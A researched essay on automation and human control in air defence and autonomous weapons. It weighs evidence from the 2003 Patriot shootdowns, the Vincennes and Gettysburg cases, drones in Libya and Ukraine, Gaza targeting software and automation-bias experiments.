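Official statements are compatible with this account but do not confirm it. The news story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's finding that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gives no further detail. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command also decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. An Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not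 stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The accounts also differ on what the computer got wrong. The Defense Science Board and Hawley, in his 2007 paper, both wrote that the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the track was false and that the aircraft was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". If he was right, a working transponder on the jet might not have helped, because the battery would have been querying a point in the sky where there was nothing to reply. The 2017 account is much more specific, and Hawley had access to the investigators, but it is one man's account, published 14 years after the event. The Board also warns that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. An automatic launch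 without a decision to fire is the most likely explanation, but it has not been proven.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the war, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so it is unknown how much harm the restriction would have done.

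### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, which gives the often-quoted friendly-fire rate of 18 percent. This figure excludes the F-16 because no Patriot fired at it.

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two mistakes in 11 would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with any true rate from about 2 to 52 percent. That assumption is also doubtful, because commanders changed the launcher procedure between the two shootdowns.

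As with automatic nuclear launch, the share of mistakes also depends on how rare real attacks are. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about nine false targets, as many as the real ones. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board reasons similarly. It estimates that some 60 Patriot units from five countries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

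Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. The chance that a battery would shoot at a given flight, which matters to a pilot, was small. But a commander deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation needs to know how often such recommendations are wrong, and in Iraq they were wrong far too often. A battery using the same software to defend against hundreds of missiles in an otherwise empty sky could have a much lower friendly-fire rate.

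### Why monitoring crews lose vigilance and skill

The Army laboratory began its assessment after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to get operators to be vigilant at the right moment. He described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

Hawley's explanation starts with the change from operating a system to supervising it. Supervisors have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and paying close attention for hours while nothing happens is hard mental work. If the system is usually right, people stop making checks that seem unnecessary. When something unusual happens, they notice it late and have to work out what is going on before they can step in. Laboratory experiments have found similar effects.

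Operators' skills fade more slowly. Operators who rarely handle an engagement themselves get little practice, and the automation leaves them only the cases it cannot handle, which are the hardest. They need to understand how the software classifies objects to know when to doubt it. Simulators can help, but Hawley points out that the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are difficult to simulate.

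The Army made these problems worse. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews first used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles, the Army cut crews' training and put less experienced people in key positions. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information and consisted largely of drills with a known right answer. An Army board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, concluded that soldiers with so little training should not be operating such a deadly weapon.

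These conclusions come from a close study of two accidents, without a comparison group of better trained crews. They are more convincing because Hawley had described most of the problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he was not simply fitting a theory to the accidents. They are also supported by the Army's 2006 tests of improved Patriot software, in which his team saw further simulated friendly-fire incidents, along with the dropped tracks and broken network connections that lead to them.

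Still, loss of vigilance does not explain the Tornado shootdown very well, because the crew that fired noticed the track, queried it and acted promptly. They trusted the label too much, but they had little information with which to challenge it. Hawley blames designers, trainers and commanders more than operators. In his experience, officials claimed to have "positive human control" of a weapon even when this meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

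### When the computer was right

Hawley observed in 2007 that the documents from Patriot's human-factors programme never mention the USS *Vincennes*, although specialists had discussed the case widely. The American cruiser, equipped with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The cruiser's captain had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch of two missiles.

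The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recorded data. The recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Men in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship probably picked up that code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his query marker on the airfield after the airliner took off. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw.

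The display contributed to the mistake. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle. Some later analysts also point out that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. Even so, the correct data were available, and a captain who believed them would have had good reason not to fire. The Patriot crews in 2003 went wrong by trusting the computer, but on the *Vincennes* more trust in the computer could have saved the airliner. An automatic block on firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes could also have saved it.

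On 12 October 2007, a computer-aimed Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing arc during an army exercise at Lohatlha, South Africa, and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a software fault. The official inquiry later blamed a broken pin in the mechanism that turned the gun, and officials said the crew had been using it in manual mode. Articles about autonomous weapons still cite the case as a runaway robot. The official explanation deserves more weight than the early speculation, and if it is correct, the accident provides very little evidence about automation.

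### The Red Sea and Kuwait

Just before 2:30 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One jet's crew ejected before a missile hit it, and another missile missed the second jet by about 100 feet. The *Gettysburg* is the same class of ship as the *Vincennes* and also carries Aegis, but unlike on the *Vincennes*, its screens showed incorrect information.

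The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation report, describes repeated failures of the ship's IFF equipment and of Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions. The people on watch did not know the IFF was not working. An officer told reporters that the software problem behind the IFF failures affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Sailors had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so a helicopter could land, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

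The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the watch team thought all friendly aircraft had landed and mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. Somebody then said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The captain made the decision to fire, which investigators judged "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that they criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's own press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (people on the cruiser did not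 speak up strongly enough), but does not mention software. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article lists the malfunctions. The automation contributed to the accident by giving the crew a poor picture of the situation, which they believed was good.

Official findings do not yet show what part, if any, automation played in the loss of three US F-15Es in Kuwait. The jets crashed at the start of March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, and their crews survived. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) identified a Patriot battery as the likely source, but Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles.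 Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets in September as lost to friendly fire, but that listing does not explain how they were shot down. Until an investigation establishes the cause, the case is not evidence for or against automatic weapons.

### What more human control would have changed

| Case | Who or what fired | Would another human approval have helped? | What else might have prevented it |
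|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The crew, on the computer's label | Only from someone with a wider view of the airspace | Narrower missile criteria; a cockpit warning that the transponder had failed |
| F-16 | The jet's pilot | Only from someone who knew where the Patriots were | A shared picture of friendly batteries |
| F/A-18 | Probably the automatic mode | Quite possibly | A clear warning that "ready" meant "fire" |
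| *Vincennes* | The crew, on the captain's order | Only from someone who checked the recorded altitude | A display showing that the aircraft was climbing |
| Lohatlha | Disputed | No, if a pin broke | Inspection; a physical stop on the gun's movement |
| *Gettysburg* | The crew, on the captain's order | Only from someone who knew where the jets were | Working IFF; an alert when it failed |

The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case for keeping a person in the loop. If the tactical director did not intend to fire, a system that needed a separate firing order would have forced him to decide. He might still have given the order, because the screen showed a ballistic missile and he had seconds to act. But he would have had a chance, absent in automatic mode, to recognise the mistake.

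In the Tornado, *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* cases, people already had the final decision, and requiring approval from another person looking at the same screen would have achieved little. The crews lacked independent information, such as a voice link to headquarters or the planned return times of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board's recommendations reflect this. The Board asked for more operator involvement in Patriot, but also for a repaired IFF system, better communications between air defences, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

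Operators who are given more control also need better training. Hawley wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Requiring such a crew to approve each shot changes who is responsible for a mistake but does little to make mistakes less likely.

### The case for automatic fire

People can also die when an air defence does not fire in time. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode and never fired. When the *Vincennes* entered the Gulf a year later, the attack still gave captains there a reason to shoot early.

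Automatic modes make most sense against many fast missiles at once. A missile flying just above the sea at slightly less than the speed of sound may not cross a ship's radar horizon until it is 25 to 30 kilometres away, which leaves about a minute and a half to respond. A crew that needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot can deal with six missiles in a minute. If 20 arrive in that minute, 14 will go unanswered unless the crew approves shots without checking them, which makes its approval meaningless. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles clearly calls for a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little can defeat its purpose by intervening too often.

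Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 partly supports him. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no missile caused damage or casualties. It called the overall missile defence "a substantial success". But nine missiles over 30 days is not a mass attack, so the war showed that the interceptors worked, but not that crews needed the automatic mode to use them. The Board said that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

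That suggests using automatic fire only against certain threats, in certain areas and for as long as an attack lasts. Ballistic missiles are good candidates because they fly faster and higher than aircraft and have nobody on board. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles did not prevent the F/A-18 accident, however. The software reported a missile that was not there, and the interceptor hit an aircraft that nobody had selected as a target. Commanders can reduce that risk by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area while automatic fire is on, but in a war like the one in Iraq they would be giving up airspace their own pilots need.

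## Autonomous weapons reported in recent wars

Unlike air defences, which fire at objects that approach them, a loitering munition searches for its target, so the person who launches it may not know what it will hit. UN investigators and journalists have reported autonomous attacks by drones and loitering munitions in Libya and Ukraine. The evidence that a machine selected the target varies greatly from case to case and is strongest for one of the oldest designs.

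### Weapons that home on radar

IAI, the maker of the Israeli Harpy, advertises it as "an autonomous weapon for all weather". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's legal case study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints a 2021 article from The Verge in which James Vincent explains how the Harpy works. A crew fires it from the ground into a target area, where it can wait for up to nine hours for an air-defence radar to switch on. The long flight time matters because radar crews often switch off their radars to avoid such weapons.

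The crew chooses the area and the kind of signal. The ICRC calls such a general description of a type of target a "target profile". The crew cannot know which radar will match the profile, or when. It is therefore clear from the weapon's design alone that the crew delegates the attack to it in advance, even if nobody has observed a particular attack.

A radar signal is at least a narrow target profile. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. But the signal doesn't show who is standing next to the radar, so the crew has to rely on what it knew about the area at launch.

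Loitering munitions are not necessarily autonomous. IAI's later Harop has a camera and a data link, which let an operator choose the target during flight, and operators steer many smaller types by hand. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that people have argued for years about which loitering munitions count as autonomous weapons.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

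In March 2021, a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on Libya's civil war. The panel described an offensive a year earlier in which forces of the UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli with Turkish support and pursued troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

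The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge to its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), by the law professor Hitoshi Nasu, contrasts it with the Harpy, which targets radars, because the Kargu-2 is an anti-personnel weapon that can select people by classifying camera images. This makes mistakes more likely, since a soldier is much harder to distinguish from a civilian than a radar is.

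The passage went almost unnoticed until late May 2021, when headlines began to suggest that robots had killed people on their own for the first time, a claim the panel had not made. A weapon that does not require a link may still have had one during the attack, and "remotely engaged" suggests that it did. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, remotely piloted aircraft hit any given convoy. The passage also does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. Vincent wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result, but in the panel's text that phrase refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems. McDonald pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to one weapon.

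The Kargu-2 claim is also thinly sourced. Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reports that a footnote attributes it to a single confidential source. That person may have been well placed to know, but an outsider cannot tell whether they watched an attack, saw how a crew had set up the drone, or only knew what the manufacturer claimed it could do.

Turkish officials and the maker rejected the claim. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously and spoke of "a manual operator pressing a button". TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that Turkey could field the capability but only engages targets it has identified with complete certainty. Both men had an interest in protecting the weapon's reputation, and neither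 produced a record of what happened in March 2020. Demir was also describing the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, whereas the UN panel wrote about Libyan forces using Turkish equipment.

STM had advertised algorithms that respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", so the company was promoting an autonomous mode while denying that anyone had used it. The advertising and the denial could both be true. The evidence supports the claim that government forces in Libya had a weapon capable of autonomous attack, but it does not establish that the weapon ever attacked autonomously.

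Nasu thinks that whether the drone could recognise people it must not attack is a more important question than who was the first person to die in this way. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a retreating force is likely to include both. Software might detect that a soldier has thrown down a rifle, but a wounded soldier may be unable to let go of his weapon, and a camera may not show an internal injury.

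### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, but most of it concerns a narrower kind of autonomy. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and many drones have crashed before reaching a target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reports that both sides have worked on machine vision as a remedy since at least mid-2023. Hunder (2025) writes in the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones.

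Soldiers call the usual function "target lock". The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software stores an image of the target, searches for it in each new video frame and corrects the drone's course if the target moves. If the link then fails, the drone keeps following the image until it hits. The link can also fail without jamming. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses operations for a Ukrainian regiment. He said that the antenna of the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, can lose contact with its satellite in a steep dive.

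With target lock, a person is in the loop when the attack begins, but nobody can call it off once the link is lost. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the lock as covering the final seconds of the flight. It can apparently last longer, since a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about marking a target from two or three kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs more than a minute to cover two kilometres. The drone will continue even if the targeted car pulls up beside a bus or the targeted soldier raises his hands during that time.

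Mex also said that the software is trained to recognise cars, motorcycles and other objects, and that if he marks a target roughly, it moves the mark onto the vehicle. With only one vehicle on the road, this just corrects his aim. If several are close together, it is less clear who selects the target, because the software may in effect choose between them, and the pilot may never learn which one was hit.

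The available descriptions are often too vague to show whether a person or the software chooses the target. UNIAN quotes Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that the LITAVR drone's guidance system "identifies the target" and steers the drone until impact. HuffPost reports that the system identifies the *selected* target. If that wording is right, a person chose the target and the software only had to find it again. UNIAN's wording could describe a drone that selects its own target.

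In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian report from September 2026, a specialist said that an operator can guide a drone to a target's area, and the drone then searches for and identifies the target on its own. If it then attacks without approval, it is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. The specialist considered fully autonomous weapons premature, because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

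Ukraine said that some of the drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the airfields beforehand, and a parked bomber is hard to mistake for anything civilian, so the drones had little left to decide. But if this account is right, nobody was in contact with those drones when they struck. Ukraine also claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, about twice the number US officials estimated, which is a reason for caution about the rest of its account.

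Drones can also coordinate an attack among themselves without choosing the target. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes small groups in which a reconnaissance drone maps the route and the bomber drones work out when and in what order to attack. Swarmer, which makes the software, says people approve the strikes.

Ukrainian policy requires a person to make every decision to strike. Zhluktenko, who is closer to the front than most commentators, said that all deployed systems still have a human in the loop "to a significant degree". This statement allows for some exceptions, but it fits the technical evidence better than claims that drones in Ukraine now generally choose their own targets.

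### How often the drones hit

The most widely quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. She wrote in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the middle of those ranges, a crew needs about seven drones per hit without the guidance and one or two with it. Even if the true improvement were half as large, it would be a strong reason to adopt the guidance.

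These are rounded estimates, not results from a controlled trial. A fair test would compare crews of similar skill attacking similar targets under similar jamming, but units may save their best drones for the most promising targets. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions. A hit rate also measures only whether the drone struck what it was following, so hitting a civilian van counts as a success if the pilot or the software mistook it for a military one.

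### The claim from Chasiv Yar

The most direct claim of a fully autonomous attack on people became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Once switched to "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers.

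If this is true, it goes well beyond target lock, because no person selected the soldiers or could have intervened. But the claim comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and became public two years after the supposed test. Ukraine has not confirmed it. He may know exactly what happened in a secret test, but he also benefits if people think Ukrainian drones are this advanced. His claim is more specific than the UN panel's, since it gives a place, a number of drones and a mode of operation, but it is still not proof.

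Gerald Mako also writes in his article that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian defence ministry's public praise for automatic final guidance. The rule may only forbid software from deciding to attack, while allowing it to steer the drone.

### Software that proposes targets in Gaza

Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli army has reportedly used in Gaza, are decision-support systems. They propose targets for a person, who is supposed to approve them, and do not fire weapons themselves. *+972 Magazine*, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* described both systems based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. Common Dreams explains that Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people. The Conversation adds that Gospel, also known by its Hebrew name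 Habsora, reportedly generates targets "almost automatically".

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list included as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) reports these figures but could not verify the sources, whom the original article did not name.

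The same officers reported both the review times and the error rates. In the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, one officer says that he and his colleagues normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that it was a man. They knew that Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases. The article also reports that, early in the war, the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

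At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake. That is only a rough guide to the harm, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the list changed over time. It also excludes relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on correctly identified militants. According to The Conversation, another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a targeted man came home, often to his family.

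The Israeli army (IDF) gave The Guardian a different account, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the army's further statement that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", but notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

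The army's and the officers' accounts of human review are easier to reconcile than their accounts of what Lavender does. On review, the army described its written rules, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war, when commanders may have let them skip steps. But the two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender scores people as likely militants. In 2023 a senior officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told a conference that the unit had used machine learning to find people who resembled known militants. That statement makes the army's flat denial hard to accept as worded, but it does not confirm the 20-second or 10 percent figures, which still rest on unnamed officers and one team of journalists.

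### Approving a strike without knowing the reason

If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each of these attacks, but that person may have had very little idea why the target was on the list. Lavender might, for example, raise a man's score because of his contacts, his phone and his movements. The officer would see his name and a high score, but not which characteristics produced it, how much each one counted, or whether the phone had belonged to someone else until last month. A commander may also have lowered the score required to be on the list, which would add thousands of weaker cases without changing how any of them looks on the screen.

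The check that the officers described, confirming that a target is male, catches an error only when the software has marked a woman. It would miss a male civil defence worker whose pattern of calls resembles a militant's, or a man with the same name as a fighter. To catch those mistakes, the officer would need to see the evidence behind the score and have time to look for evidence against it.

A longer review is not necessarily a better one. An officer who spends an hour on a target but consults only the records the software used to score it is likely to reach the same answer as the software. The crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 had a similar problem, since everything they could see came from the system that had made the mistake. The tendency to accept a machine's output makes this worse, but even a sceptical officer needs independent information to check that output.

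### The 2026 war with Iran

Much less is public about AI in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Mako describes AI-assisted targeting as already in use in that war, but names no system and gives no review time or error rate. He writes that under current US concepts, AI may help detect, identify or rank targets, while a person makes the final decision to attack.

Like the Israeli army's reply about Lavender, that describes policy. It does not show how many proposals each officer had to review in Iran, what evidence they saw or how often they rejected one. Without those details, nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether human approval there was a serious check or a formality.

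### Why autonomy is hard to prove from outside

A Kargu-2, like Anduril's Altius, looks the same from outside whether or not a person controls it, because autonomy is a matter of programming, as Kallenborn told The Verge. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. The common kinds of evidence each leave out different information.

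| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's publicity | The weapon is supposed to have an autonomous mode | Whether the mode works, and whether anyone used it |
| Wreckage | Which sensors, computers and antennas the weapon carried | Whether a person chose the target before launch |
| Drone video | How the drone flew after losing contact | Who marked the target, and whether the software changed it |
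| Confidential witness | How a unit used the weapon | Whether the witness saw the attack, and how typical it was |
| Official denial | What the rules require | Whether the unit followed them |

A recent Russian drone shows that wreckage may not reveal whether a person selected the target. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya strike drone that had hit a Ukrainian facility. According to *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026), the drone had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. This is good evidence that no operator steered it to the target or could have recalled it. But the facility was presumably a fixed site, so someone could have loaded its position or picture before launch. In that case a person selected the target, and the drone would be more like a cheap cruise missile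 than a weapon that finds its own targets.

Video can also be misleading. TWZ (The War Zone) examined two clips of supposedly "automated" Ukrainian drones and judged the claims a bit overblown, because an autopilot may have held the drone on course after the link weakened. A clip of a drone following a moving vehicle after losing contact would be stronger evidence of tracking. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, in which the target lock continues after the signal is lost. This footage is more persuasive than a manufacturer's demonstration because it came from the enemy, but it does not prove that a person set the lock.

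Digital records could answer the question. For a drone, the most useful records would show when the operator marked a target, what the image contained, whether the drone was allowed to search for other targets, when the link failed, whether the software switched to a different object, and when the warhead armed. The control station can record events only until the link fails, and the explosion usually destroys any later records. But an army could securely store a copy of each drone's software and mission settings before launch. That copy would show whether the unit had allowed the drone to choose its own targets, even if the drone was destroyed.

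Inspecting a captured or unused drone is less conclusive, because an engineer could find out what the software can do but not which mode a crew selected on a particular day. An update could also change those capabilities a week later.

Target-proposing software should be easier to investigate, because the computers it runs on survive the attack. The system could record what each officer saw, how long they looked at it, which original sources they opened and how many proposals they rejected. If a later audit found that 10 percent of the proposals were wrong and the officers had rejected only 1 percent, they must have missed at least nine-tenths of the errors. Neither Israel nor the United States has published records that would let outsiders make that comparison.

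## Experiments on people who supervise machines

A person who must approve a machine's choice, or can veto it, controls that choice only if their answer depends on whether the machine is right. Approving everything delays the machine's mistakes without preventing them. Armies do not publish how often their officers approve such mistakes, but psychologists can measure how often people do so in a laboratory by deciding in advance which of the machine's proposals will be wrong.

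Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An officer who overrules a correct missile warning can lose a ship, so an experiment that counts only the bad advice people accept leaves out a serious kind of error.

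### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) present what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

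Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They could then keep their answer or change it. The instructions said either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random.

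To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
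| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the best measure of over-reliance, because the second row also includes rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make the mistake of following wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the public almost one time in five. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

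The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But their totals are about what you would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The study therefore shows a difference in over-reliance but gives little evidence of how common under-reliance was.

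The cause of the difference is also uncertain. West Point teaches cadets about AI and military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helps, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex, and none of these predicted who would follow wrong advice. Military training remains a possible explanation, as does anything else that sets West Point cadets apart. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

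Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whether it was human or AI, while the public's answers hardly varied with the description. The exact rates are uncertain. The paper's tables show cadets switching in 14 percent of advised rounds and the public in 23 percent, but its text gives figures about half as large.

### Does knowing about AI help?

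The public sample came from a larger experiment by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final article 2024), they gave the test to 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI using two quiz questions, what the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience of programming and AI applications.

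People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their explanation, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge know when to check it.

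About half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The fall to 16 percent could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one is more informative. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, it rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

This suggests that knowledge improves judgement, but the evidence is limited at the top of the scale because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. In the later West Point comparison, AI background made no detectable difference to whether people followed wrong advice, although that analysis covered only 870 rounds.

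### Simulated flights and falling vigilance

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how people monitor machines by asking them to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour than during it. Later researchers found a similar problem in people who supervise automation, even when they are not bored. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention.

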